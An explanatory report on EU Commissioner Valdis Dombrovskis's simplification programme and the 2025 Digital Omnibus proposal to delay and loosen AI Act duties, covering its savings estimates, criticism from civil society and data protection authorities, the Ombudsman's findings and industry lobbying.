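# Valdis Dombrovskis, EU simplification and the 2025 Digital Omnibus

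## What is the EU's simplification drive, and what did Dombrovskis promise?

Valdis Dombrovskis is the Latvian member of the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union. Since 1 December 2024 he has been Commissioner for Economy and Productivity and for Implementation and Simplification. In the second role he coordinates the simplification programme, which the Commission says is meant to make EU rules cheaper and easier to follow while keeping their policy goals. The programme's seventh package, the Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025, included a proposal to delay and loosen duties under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

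The Commission proposes EU laws but cannot change them by itself. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, amend and adopt its proposals. The three bodies usually settle the final text in closed negotiations called trilogues. Dombrovskis could therefore promise what the Commission would propose and how it would prepare its proposals, but not what would become law.

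### The AI Act before the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sets duties according to the risk of each use. It bans a few practices, such as some forms of scoring people on their social behaviour. It places strict duties on high-risk systems, which either stand alone in listed fields such as hiring and credit scoring or are built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. Companies that supply these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Some other systems carry only transparency duties, such as making sure a chatbot's users know they are dealing with a machine. Most remaining uses face few new duties or none. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models on which chatbots run.

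These duties phase in over three years. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Most of the rest, including the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. Suppliers of high-risk systems embedded in products had until 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus proposed moving both high-risk dates.

### Dombrovskis and his two portfolios

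Dombrovskis was Latvia's finance minister from 2002 to 2004, a member of the European Parliament until 2009, and then prime minister of three consecutive governments from March 2009 to January 2014. He has been in the Commission since 2014, where his earlier responsibilities included financial services, economic policy and trade. He described this career in written answers to Parliament before his confirmation (Dombrovskis, 2024, *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate*).

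The economic half of Dombrovskis's portfolio covers the EU's rules on national budgets and its post-pandemic recovery fund. On simplification, he has no body of law of his own to rewrite. In his opening statement at the confirmation hearing on 7 November 2024, which the news site IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted, he said that each commissioner would review the existing rules in their own field, and that he would coordinate the effort and report directly to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president.

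Henna Virkkunen of Finland, the Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, is the commissioner responsible for digital law. The European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*, a notice from November 2026, places the work on the digital rulebook under her leadership and cites the two Digital Omnibus bills as part of it. Dombrovskis is answerable for the simplification programme's targets and methods, while Virkkunen is answerable for the Commission's proposed changes to the AI Act.

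### The case for simplification

The programme takes its diagnosis from Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy, whose 2024 report to the European Commission covered the future of European competitiveness. According to the Commission's *A simpler and faster Europe* (2025), Draghi argued that rules have piled up at different levels of government, grown more complex and proved hard to put into practice, which limits growth. His report also went beyond regulation, and its three main areas for action were innovation, decarbonisation and security.

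Dombrovskis repeated the diagnosis almost word for word when he presented the programme to Parliament's legal affairs committee on 18 February 2025. In the speech, which IEU Monitoring (2025) reprinted, he also cited survey findings that more than 60% of EU companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment and that 55% of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) name regulatory obstacles and administrative burdens as their greatest challenge. The figures measure companies' opinions and do not separate EU rules from national ones.

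At the 2024 hearing, Dombrovskis said that an hour an entrepreneur spends on forms is an hour lost to developing the business. In his account, small firms suffer most because they have the least staff to spare, and the hours lost across hundreds of thousands of firms lower investment and productivity and make Europe less attractive to foreign capital and talent. He made the argument most fully around the start of 2026 in *Releasing the handbrake on Europe’s growth*, an article for the Portuguese news site ECO. He wrote that Europe had been trying to drive its economy forward with the handbrake on, and argued that slow growth shrinks Europe's weight in the world and so weakens its ability to defend its interests. He cited a finding by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that 3.9% of EU employees work in compliance and only 1.7% in research.

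The OECD comparison is striking, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. Some compliance staff enforce rules that any government would want, and a company that needs fewer of them will not necessarily hire researchers. The direct savings are also modest, since the programme's full target of €37.5 billion a year is about 0.2% of the EU's annual output of roughly €18 trillion. For simplification to lift growth noticeably, most of the gain would have to come from investment and innovation that the rules now hold back, and neither the speech nor the article estimates how large that gain would be.

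### How the programme works

The Commission adopted its plan on 11 February 2025, in the communication *A simpler and faster Europe*. The plan starts with gathering evidence through two new forms of consultation. In an "implementation dialogue", a commissioner meets groups that a policy affects, such as companies, trade unions, local authorities and civil society organisations, to hear what works and what does not. Each commissioner must hold at least two a year. In a more technical "reality check", officials ask practitioners, mainly in smaller companies, how a rule works day to day, whether the assumptions behind it were right, and whether a planned change would save money.

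The findings feed into a "stress test" of existing law, in which each commissioner examines the laws in their field for duplication, contradictions and requirements that are no longer useful. Commissioners do this through evaluations of single laws and "fitness checks" of whole policy areas, and the Commission scheduled 37 of these for 2025. Dombrovskis later set a deadline of the end of 2029 for reviewing all EU law.

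When the review finds something to cut, the Commission proposes a change, often through an omnibus, which is a single bill that amends several laws. An omnibus can deal with overlaps between laws that separate bills would miss. The Commission also asked Parliament and the Council to consider fast-tracking these bills and not to change other parts of the laws being amended. Each commissioner reports to both institutions every year on the results, and the Commission uses these reports to prepare its next annual work programme.

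The Commission announced the first omnibuses without waiting for this cycle, in its work programme for 2025, on the same day as the new consultation tools. It based its priorities on earlier contacts with stakeholders, including a call for evidence that had closed in December 2023 with about 200 responses.

The early simplification plans barely mentioned the AI Act. The digital package that the European Commission outlined in February 2025 dealt mainly with cybersecurity reporting and data rules. The Commission also promised to assess, within the first year of its term, whether digital law as a whole suited smaller businesses, and a footnote listed the AI Act among seven digital laws. Dombrovskis did not mention the Act in his February speech, when he described the digital package as a way to spare companies from reporting the same thing twice. He had not mentioned it in his opening statement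 in 2024 either. *Regulatory simplification is not a deregulation agenda, says Valdis Dombrovskis*, a report of the hearing by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, lists the priorities he gave to members of Parliament as environmental sustainability, data protection, energy, farm payments and the use of EU funds.

### The targets and what they count

The Commission aims to cut administrative costs by at least 25% for all companies, and by at least 35% for SMEs, before its term ends in 2029. In March 2023, the previous Commission had set a 25% target for reporting alone, and at the 2024 hearing Dombrovskis still spoke of reporting obligations, according to the European Parliament's *Hearing of Commissioner-designate Valdis Dombrovskis* (2024). The February 2025 plan extended these percentages from reporting to all recurring administrative costs.

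Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put those costs at €150 billion in 2022, and the target of €37.5 billion a year is a quarter of that. The baseline is approximate because Eurostat updated an expert group's 2012 estimates using trends in the few member states that had data. The Commission set no separate sum for the 35% target.

The baseline covers recurring paperwork, such as filing reports and keeping records. It excludes one-off costs and the cost of meeting a standard in substance, for example by redesigning a product to make it safer. The Commission said it would reduce those costs too where it could, but set no figure. The target also does not count the benefits of a rule. A bill could therefore remove an important safeguard and barely change the total if most of the safeguard's cost was in engineering. Changing a widely used form could save a great deal without removing any protection.

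The Commission's estimated savings have grown quickly towards the target. The European Commission's *Simplification, Implementation and Enforcement* (2025), the first annual overview, counted six omnibuses and estimated that they and other initiatives would save €8.6 billion a year, over a fifth of the target. The omnibus on companies' sustainability duties was the largest item, at €4.5 billion. Dombrovskis's article gave higher figures of ten proposals and at least €15 billion. By November 2026 there were twelve omnibuses, and the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) estimated that they and other measures "could save" €22.3 billion a year once fully implemented. That is 59% of the target after two years of a five-year term.

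The second annual overview report, published on the same day in November 2026, covers the twelve months to 31 July 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* (2026), the Commission proposed six omnibuses in that period and expects them, with other initiatives, to save €13 billion a year. Four omnibuses were in force, covering sustainability duties, investment funds, farm policy and biocidal products, and so was the AI part of the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the Council had reached political agreement on three more.

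All of these sums are forecasts of what the proposals would save companies. The Commission estimated the net savings from its 2022 to 2024 proposals at nearly €14 billion, but acknowledged in a note to the February 2025 plan that some of the measures were not yet law and that amendments had reduced the savings from others. That estimate also makes it hard to accept the claim in Dombrovskis's article that one year of the new programme had simplified EU law more than the whole previous decade. He did not say how he had measured this.

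### The two commitments of 2024

Before a new Commission takes office, Parliament questions each nominee in writing and at a public hearing. Dombrovskis made two commitments during this questioning, and critics later attacked the Digital Omnibus on both points.

The first concerned the limits of simplification. Dombrovskis wrote that he would reduce burdens, remove contradictions between laws and improve enforcement "while preserving our policy goals and standing up against deregulation". Deregulation here means removing or weakening the protections that rules provide. At the hearing, he told members that "simplification does not mean de-regulation" and that the Commission would not compromise its policy goals or its high social and environmental standards.

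MEPs disagreed about simplification. Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party, wanted the EU to drop two rules for every new one. Dombrovskis replied that screening existing law would move in that direction. Lara Wolters, a Dutch social democrat, and Marie Toussaint, a French Green, feared that the exercise would undo social and environmental standards. Agence Europe reported that he answered them with the example of the EU's corporate due diligence directive, which requires large companies to look for abuses in their supply chains. The directive does not directly cover SMEs, but large companies pass their requests for data down to them.

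That case was easy because nobody had meant small suppliers to carry the burden, and lifting it need not weaken the law's purpose. It is harder to say what counts as simplification when lawmakers intended a duty and a company saves money because it no longer has to perform it. His reply did not address this, but his later article suggests that he defines simplification broadly. He said the sustainability omnibus would exempt more than 80% of businesses from complex or excessive reporting requirements, and presented it as proof that the EU could meet its objectives while lowering burdens.

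Dombrovskis's second commitment concerned impact assessments, the formal studies the Commission makes of a proposal's likely effects and the alternatives to it before adopting the proposal. In a 2016 agreement with Parliament and the Council on better law-making, the Commission had undertaken to produce one for every major initiative. The legal affairs committee asked Dombrovskis whether it would do so. He replied that he would make sure his fellow commissioners kept to the undertaking, and that any new proposal with "significant economic, social and environmental impacts" would come with an impact assessment. The promise therefore covered bills that other commissioners led, including those on digital law, but only if their impacts were "significant", a term he did not define.

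He attached two safeguards to it. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a panel of five Commission officials and four outside experts, would keep checking the quality of the assessments, and the Commission would make the evidence and the board's opinions available with each proposal. He also wanted Parliament and the Council to do more assessment themselves. They had agreed in 2016 to assess the effects of their own substantial amendments, but he told the hearing that they had never fully done so.

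Three months later, the Commission was less definite in its plan about what it would do in return. It said it would give "due consideration" to the principles of better law-making when making simplification proposals.

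## What did the Digital Omnibus propose to change in the AI Act, and why?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems by up to 16 months, because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Companies and some governments had spent months asking for a pause.

### How a delay became Commission policy

The AI Act describes the requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, for example that a system must be accurate and robust. Harmonised standards turn these requirements into technical specifications that engineers can follow. The standards are voluntary, but authorities presume that a company following them complies with the law. In some cases, the company can then assess its own system instead of paying an outside assessor.

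The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. The two bodies missed their deadline of 31 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Digital Omnibus. Many national governments also missed their deadline of 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. Such delays also hold up the approval of outside assessors, without whom some high-risk systems cannot go on sale.

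Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, floated a "stop-the-clock" measure, which would postpone duties already in law. In June, Virkkunen said she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were not ready in time. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, used an open letter in early July to ask for a two-year pause. In September, Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules until the EU better understood their drawbacks, while a Commission official said a pause was "not on the table". On 23 October, national leaders asked the Commission for further simplification packages, including one on digital rules, and four weeks later the Commission proposed the delay.

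The Commission's consultations support the complaint about standards. In a spring consultation, 77.5% of the companies developing AI named the lack of standards, guidance and other support as their main difficulty. In a separate panel of SMEs, more reported uncertainty about what the Act covered and which rules applied (30%) than trouble getting standards or guidance (18%). Clearer guidance could help the uncertain SMEs without delaying the rules. Consumer associations and some standards bodies warned that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

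American pressure may also have played a part. At a Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation of AI. On 7 November the Financial Times reported that the Commission was considering pausing parts of the Act under pressure from large technology companies and the Trump administration. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission stood fully behind the Act and its objectives, and was still considering whether to delay parts of it. In the bill, the Commission gave only practical reasons for the delay.

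The European Commission's staff document lists 45 organisations that officials met while preparing the package. They include Google, IBM, Uber and AmCham, the American business lobby, as well as European industry federations and the digital rights groups EDRi and noyb. AmCham EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), published the day after the launch, welcomed the new high-risk timetable but said the proposal did not go far enough in some areas. BusinessEurope, a European employers' federation, argued that the package answered long-standing demands from European business owners and was "not about yielding to external pressure". It is clear that US companies had access to the officials drafting the bills and that European companies also wanted a delay, but this evidence does not establish how much weight the Commission gave to Washington.

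### The conditional timetable

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the bill to amend the AI Act, tied the start of the high-risk duties to a formal Commission decision that adequate support for compliance was available. The duties would apply to stand-alone systems six months after that decision and to embedded systems after 12 months. Even without a decision, they would apply no later than 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded ones.

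The support could include harmonised standards, Commission guidelines or "common specifications", which are technical rules the Commission can adopt itself. The bill did not define "adequate" or require all three, so the Commission could have started the countdown with guidelines alone or waited for a full set of standards. Parliament and the Council would have had no vote on the decision.

For example, a company that sells a tool for screening job applicants' CVs, which is a stand-alone high-risk system, would have duties from 2 August 2026 under the original Act. Under the proposal, if the Commission confirmed on 1 February 2027 that support was ready, those duties would begin six months later, on 1 August 2027. If it never confirmed this, they would begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned. A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would make no difference, because the six months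 would end after 2 December.

The start date also determines which systems are exempt from the duties. The Act already exempted most high-risk systems on the market before the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. The bill moved this cut-off along with the start date, and clarified that the exemption covers further units of the same type and model. If the Commission never confirmed readiness, a CV-screening tool first sold in October 2027 could stay on sale indefinitely without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as its design did not change significantly. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from its first sale. Systems intended for public authorities would have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

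The Commission argued that companies would face much higher costs if the duties applied before the standards existed. It acknowledged that a delay could postpone the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, but considered the delay proportionate because the rules might otherwise be unworkable or extremely costly. It prepared no impact assessment, saying that the amendments were technical and left no policy options it could meaningfully compare.

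### The other changes to the AI Act

Since February 2025, the Act has required companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems to ensure that their staff have "a sufficient level of AI literacy", whatever the risk of the system. The bill would remove this duty and instead require the Commission and member states to encourage training in AI literacy. The Commission considered a single duty unsuitable for so many kinds of organisation, and businesses complained that they could not tell what level was sufficient. Organisations that use high-risk systems would still have to assign human oversight to people with the necessary training.

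The bill would also extend relief for smaller firms. The Act lets SMEs, which have fewer than 250 employees, file simplified technical documentation, and it sets lower maximum fines for them. The bill would give both advantages to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the SME category but have fewer than 750 employees. The Commission argued that growing firms face many of the same burdens as SMEs but suddenly come under the rules for large companies. The bill would also let all SMEs run a simplified quality management system, an option the Act reserves for microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees.

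Some systems used in a high-risk field are exempt from the strict duties because they perform only a narrow or preparatory task. The supplier itself decides whether its system qualifies, and under the original Act it must then register the system in an EU database. The bill would remove the registration duty, which the Commission called disproportionate for systems that pose no significant risk. The supplier would still have to document its reasoning before putting the system on the market and show it to national authorities on request.

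The bill would allow wider use of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias in AI. To find out whether a CV-screening tool rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often, a developer may need to know the applicants' ethnicity. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits the use of such data. The AI Act makes an exception for suppliers of high-risk systems when the data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The bill would extend the exception to suppliers and users of all AI systems and models, and lower the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The Commission argued that systems outside the high-risk category can discriminate too. A company could use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It would have to restrict access, avoid sharing the data with other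 parties and delete them once it had corrected the bias.

Companies that supply generative AI must mark its output so that software can recognise the text, images, audio or video as artificial. This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The bill would give companies until 2 February 2027 to comply, but only for systems already on the market by the original date, because businesses had warned that adding marking to existing systems was costly and technically difficult.

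The bill would also expand the powers of the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. National authorities oversee most of the systems built on those models. The AI Office would have sole responsibility for a system whenever the same company developed both the system and the underlying model. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides for member states, gives ChatGPT as an example. The office would also supervise AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, while national authorities would continue to supervise AI embedded in regulated products.

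Centralising enforcement would give companies one regulator instead of up to 27, but would not remove any of their duties. Many governments had asked for more central oversight because they lacked experts. The Commission estimated that the office would take on at least 230 systems, plus up to 100 more embedded in platforms, and would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff for its new tasks. The same staff would run an EU-level "sandbox" from 2028, in which companies could test new systems under supervision before selling them.

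### The data proposal

The second bill, the data proposal, would fold three other data laws into the Data Act, which governs data sharing and switching between cloud services. It would also repeal most of a 2019 law on online platforms' dealings with business users, and amend the GDPR. Data with names replaced by codes would no longer count as personal data for a recipient who could not identify the people concerned. Companies could rely on their "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent, to use personal data for developing and running AI, although people could object. Websites would have to let users refuse cookies with one click and respect that choice for six months, but would need no consent for some low-risk uses such as counting visits. Organisations could use one portal to report a cyberattack under five EU laws, and would have to notify data protection authorities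 only of breaches that posed a high risk to people.

### How the commissioners presented the package

Dombrovskis, Virkkunen and Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection, presented the package on 19 November 2025, according to Europe.Table's *Omnibus package on AI and data* (2025). Dombrovskis made the economic case, saying that closing the innovation gap and cutting red tape were "key drivers to boost the EU's productivity" and that the Digital Omnibus sought to do both, as quoted in Bonini's *EU simplification efforts now reach the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Mondaq's *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* also quotes him as saying that Europe had not "reaped the full benefits of the digital revolution" and could not let itself fall behind.

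Virkkunen said that simpler laws, better access to data and a digital "business wallet" would give companies room to develop innovations and market them in Europe. The Commission proposed the wallet, a tool for dealing with authorities, the same day. McGrath said the privacy changes would keep the GDPR effective while responding to calls for clearer rules, and that the package balanced competitiveness with fundamental rights. In these quoted remarks, Dombrovskis did not mention the late standards or the new dates for high-risk systems.

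### What the €5 billion estimate means

The European Commission's launch news article, *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), put the savings at up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The Commission's questions and answers, *Digital Package*, described this sum as "one-off savings" between the launch and 2029, but Bonini reported at least €5 billion a year. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) gave a total of €6.055 billion.

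The European Commission's staff document estimates that businesses would save up to €1.34 billion every year and a further €1.04 billion once, assuming the changes start to apply in early 2027. Three years of the annual savings plus the one-off amount match the document's total of €5.05 billion for 2029, so the €5 billion is a cumulative figure for about three years. Adding about €1 billion in savings for public authorities gives Clifford Chance's higher number. Nearly half of the savings for businesses would come from the cookie rules. Only the recurring €1.34 billion is comparable with the simplification programme's target of €37.5 billion a year, and it is less than 4% of that target.

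The AI changes account for up to €429 million a year, or about a quarter of the three-year total. The bill's own range of €297 million to €433 million also includes €3.7 million for national authorities. Companies' savings come from four changes:

| Change | Estimated saving per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | €222.75 million | 222,750 companies save €1,000 each |
| Delay to high-risk duties | €68 million to €204 million | Complying without standards costs 34% more |
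| Relief for small mid-caps | €2.5 million | 1,250 companies save €2,000 each |
| Registration | €148,500 | 1,485 companies save €100 each |

More than half of the upper estimate depends on the officials' own approximation of €1,000 for AI literacy. They had surveyed 44 signatories of the AI Pact, a group of companies that had volunteered to apply parts of the Act early. Many of those who gave a figure reported much higher costs, but large companies were over-represented, and the officials noted that companies train staff even without a legal duty. Bonini reported savings of €225 million a year from relief for smaller companies, which matches the literacy and mid-cap savings combined, and almost all of that comes from literacy. The mid-cap estimate appears to contain an error, since its stated assumptions produce about 520 companies instead of 1,250, but the sums involved are small.

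The 34% cost increase comes from the same survey. Four in ten respondents to that question gave no estimate, and the average is 34% only if they are counted as expecting no increase. Counting them that way may make the figure too low.

A larger problem is that the €5 billion total includes three full years of savings from the delay, at the top estimate of €204 million a year. The high-risk duties would apply by December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for embedded ones, whether or not the standards were ready. If the standards arrived sooner, companies would have avoided the extra cost from then on even under the original timetable. Counting one year of delay instead of three would reduce the AI share from about €1.29 billion to €880 million. More broadly, the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the package's savings estimates "overly simplistic and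 one-sided" and warns that negative effects could outweigh the savings.

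## What did critics object to, and how did the Commission answer?

Campaign groups said the Digital Omnibus would weaken protections for people, that the Commission had not properly studied its effects, and that large technology companies had shaped it. Industry federations welcomed the package, but several wanted it to go further. The Commission answered some of these objections in the AI proposal and others in a plan for better lawmaking, which Dombrovskis presented in April 2026.

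### Protection under the AI Act

Opposition began on the day of the launch. In *Digital omnibus package set to further amplify Big Tech’s dominance in Europe*, the Balanced Economy Project called the package a rollback of protections and criticised the delay for high-risk systems. Amnesty International, the consumer federation BEUC and the digital rights groups EDRi and noyb also objected. In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, set out a detailed case against the package in *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back*.

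The critics' strongest objection to the AI proposal was that it would delete Article 49(2) of the AI Act, which requires suppliers to register systems that they have themselves exempted from the high-risk duties under Article 6(3). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl described registration as the safeguard that made up for letting companies assess themselves. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now called the change "the biggest, most ridiculous loophole in the AI Act".

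The Commission replied that registration is disproportionate for systems without significant risk, but it assumed that suppliers classify their systems correctly, which the critics doubt. National authorities could still ask suppliers for their reasoning, so the campaigners exaggerated when they said that no public oversight would remain. But an authority can only ask about systems it knows exist, and the database would help it find them. Dropping the registration requirement was expected to save only €100 per company.

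The EU's data protection authorities also opposed the deletion. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In a joint opinion on the AI proposal, announced on 21 January, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) supported the aim of easing burdens and welcomed the plan for EU-level sandboxes. But they warned that ending registration would significantly weaken accountability and give suppliers a reason to claim undeserved exemptions.

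The campaigners' other main objection was that the delay would let companies sell risky systems for at least another year "without any safeguards". This is an overstatement, because privacy, equality and product safety laws already apply to AI. In 2024, for example, Italy's data protection authority fined a subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo €5 million under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions. The subsidiary had used a rating system to assign orders and cut off workers automatically. But a fine comes after the harm, while the high-risk duties require suppliers to manage risks before selling a system. The data proposal would also loosen Article 22 by letting companies automate decisions necessary for a contract even when a person could make them.

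The Commission answered that companies and authorities could not apply the high-risk rules well without standards. This is a good reason to postpone duties whose details depend on standards, such as those on accuracy and robustness, but it is less convincing for duties that companies can carry out without them. The EDPB and EDPS asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for some obligations, such as transparency, and to make any delay as short as possible.

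Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that statistical methods for correcting bias often fail and would give companies an excuse to collect more sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health. The Commission replied that systems outside the high-risk category can discriminate too. The EDPB and EDPS accepted wider use of sensitive data, but only where bias could cause sufficiently serious harm. In their full opinion, they also recommended keeping the "strictly necessary" test for high-risk systems.

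The authorities also wanted companies to keep their duty to ensure AI literacy, with new duties for governments to promote training added to it. Following this advice would have removed the largest saving in the AI proposal.

Critics objected more strongly to the data proposal. Noyb and EDRi said that coded data would count as personal only for companies able to identify the people concerned, and that companies could exploit this to avoid the GDPR. In a second joint opinion in February, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the new definition of personal data, which they said did not follow the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. But they welcomed the Commission's steps towards more uniform and predictable rules.

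### Evidence, consultation and the Ombudsman

Critics also attacked how the Commission had prepared the package. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) argued that skipping public consultations and impact assessments had left a gap for technology companies to fill. The AI proposal did lack an impact assessment and came with a staff working document instead. But the complaint about consultation is too broad, because the Commission had surveyed companies and held a public call for evidence on the digital package. Many of the industry demands that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote come from responses to that call.

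In 2024, Dombrovskis promised impact assessments for any new proposal with significant effects. The Commission's argument that the AI amendments were technical and left no meaningful options to compare is hard to accept. It could have compared a shorter delay with a longer one, fixed dates with conditional ones, or a general delay with one limited to duties that needed standards. By the Commission's own account, the delay could postpone benefits for fundamental rights and save companies up to €204 million a year. These effects are significant in any ordinary sense, although the Commission could argue that the promise did not apply because Dombrovskis had left "significant" undefined.

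Six days after the launch, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, criticised the Commission for similar omissions in earlier bills. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions and makes recommendations, which are not binding. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) concerned three other cases, not the Digital Omnibus:

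- **Corporate sustainability:** the February 2025 proposal to amend the due diligence directive, part of the first omnibus in Dombrovskis's programme.
- **Migrant smuggling:** two proposals from November 2023.
- **Farm policy:** a March 2024 proposal to relax environmental conditions for farmers after widespread protests.

The previous Commission had made the migration and farm proposals. In all three cases, the Commission cited urgency as a reason for skipping an impact assessment and a public consultation. It told the Ombudsman that its "Better Regulation" rules, which normally require these steps, were policymaking tools, not binding law, and allowed exemptions. On the sustainability bill, it said that demanding duties were about to apply and companies needed relief quickly.

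Anjinho accepted that the Commission needed some discretion, but found that it interpreted urgency so broadly that its political leaders could apply the term to almost anything. The Commission had also kept poor records of why it granted exemptions. In the farm case, it published its supporting analysis more than nine months after the proposal, when the law had been in place for seven months. In the sustainability case, it gave its departments less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment. She concluded that together these shortcomings amounted to maladministration, and recommended that the Commission define urgency, record and explain its exemptions, and set a procedure for preparing urgent bills properly.

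The Commission replied in February 2026. It maintained that it had objective reasons to act urgently in all three cases, but agreed to consider clearer criteria for urgency. It also promised to publish its reasons for each exemption, to consult interested groups even on urgent bills, and to publish the supporting analysis within three months of a proposal.

### Dombrovskis's plan for better lawmaking

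The Commission turned this reply into a procedure in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook*, which it adopted on 28 April 2026. Dombrovskis presented the plan that day. In *Remarks by Commissioner Dombrovskis*, he promised "a more thorough pathway for urgent initiatives" and said that more bills would come with impact assessments. He did not mention the Ombudsman or the Digital Omnibus.

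Under the plan, the Commission will decide whether a bill is urgent by considering shocks or crises, the consequences of waiting, legal deadlines, and a "political context creating a need for urgent action". An urgent bill with significant expected effects should still have an impact assessment where feasible, and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board will review it. The Commission will also, "in principle", hold a public call for evidence.

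In exceptional cases, Dombrovskis, as the commissioner responsible for better regulation, may waive these requirements. The Commission must then publish an analysis of the problem, the chosen approach, and the main costs and benefits within three months of the proposal. It must also record the exemption and explain it in the text accompanying the proposal.

Environmental and civil society groups were unconvinced. In *The Commission wants Better Regulation, but for whom?* (2026), the EEB, a federation of environmental groups, welcomed some of the steps to improve enforcement but warned that the plan could entrench "political shortcuts". The groups behind the three complaints told the Ombudsman that simplification should never count as a reason for urgency. They also objected that the simplification commissioner could decide on exemptions for bills in his own field, because the rules named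 nobody to decide in his place.

The European Ombudsman closed the three cases on 23 June 2026. In her *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), Anjinho called the Commission's response constructive overall but still had several doubts. She considered "political context" too vague and feared that urgent lawmaking could become the norm. She also noted that political leaders had requested the exemptions in the cases she examined, whereas the new record-keeping commitments seemed to cover only requests from departments.

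Consultation also remained weak. A call for evidence takes place early, when the public knows little about the options the Commission is considering, so Anjinho wanted people to be able to comment on its preferred options too. She also doubted that a three-month deadline for the analysis would help when Parliament and the Council could pass a bill within a few months. She found no grounds for further inquiries for the time being, but said she would monitor how the Commission revised and applied its rules.

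Corporate Europe Observatory had complained separately about the digital package. The June decision did not address that complaint, so it did not settle whether the Commission had prepared the Digital Omnibus properly.

The April plan therefore addresses only part of the objection about process. It should make exemptions easier to see and challenge, but most of its new safeguards apply to urgent bills. The Commission had justified the missing assessment for the AI proposal by calling the changes technical. A new category of "targeted initiatives" is more relevant to such bills, as it covers those that improve how a law works without significantly altering its goals. The Commission says it will assess more of these bills, in proportion to their expected effects. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board will make recommendations on them but will not give the positive or negative opinions it issues on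 major proposals. If the Commission again decided that a delay to the AI Act was a technical change, the plan would not clearly require a full impact assessment.

Dombrovskis also renewed his call for Parliament and the Council to assess their own substantial amendments. The Commission proposed a shared definition of such amendments, a simple method for calculating their costs and a short template for the results. According to the plan, Parliament used to assess some of its amendments but has stopped, and the Council has never assessed any.

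### Lobbying and access

The evidence that technology companies influenced the package consists mainly of spending figures, meetings and similarities between their demands and the bills. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance*, a report by the Dutch research group SOMO. According to Friends of the Earth Europe's *Von der Leyen follows industry dictated shadow roadmap*, which concerned deregulation in general, 40% of the meetings held by commissioners' personal staff were with individual companies. These figures measure the companies' spending and access but not what they achieved.

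The comparison of texts is more informative. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl set the proposed changes beside the positions of companies and trade associations. Some of the demands concerning the AI Act came very close to what the Commission proposed, while others went much further:

| Subject | Industry demand | Commission proposal |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | DIGITALEUROPE: wait at least 12 months after standards are published | Wait six or 12 months after the Commission confirms support is ready, with final dates in 2027 and 2028 |
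| AI Act as a whole | Meta: pause implementation and enforcement | No general pause |
| Registration | Dot Europe: end it for systems whose suppliers justify an exemption | End it for these systems |
| Registration | DIGITALEUROPE: abolish it entirely, along with the databases | Keep it for high-risk systems |
| Sensitive data | Google: allow its use against bias in all AI systems and general-purpose models | Allow this, subject to safeguards |

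DIGITALEUROPE and Dot Europe are trade associations whose members include large US technology companies. The matches on registration and sensitive data show that the Commission proposed what these companies wanted, but not that it did so because they asked. The Good Lobby found close matches for seven of the eight changes in the analysis. For the other change, on automated decisions, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl themselves thought insurers had the most influence. A stronger test would also count the demands the Commission rejected and check which other groups had asked for the same changes.

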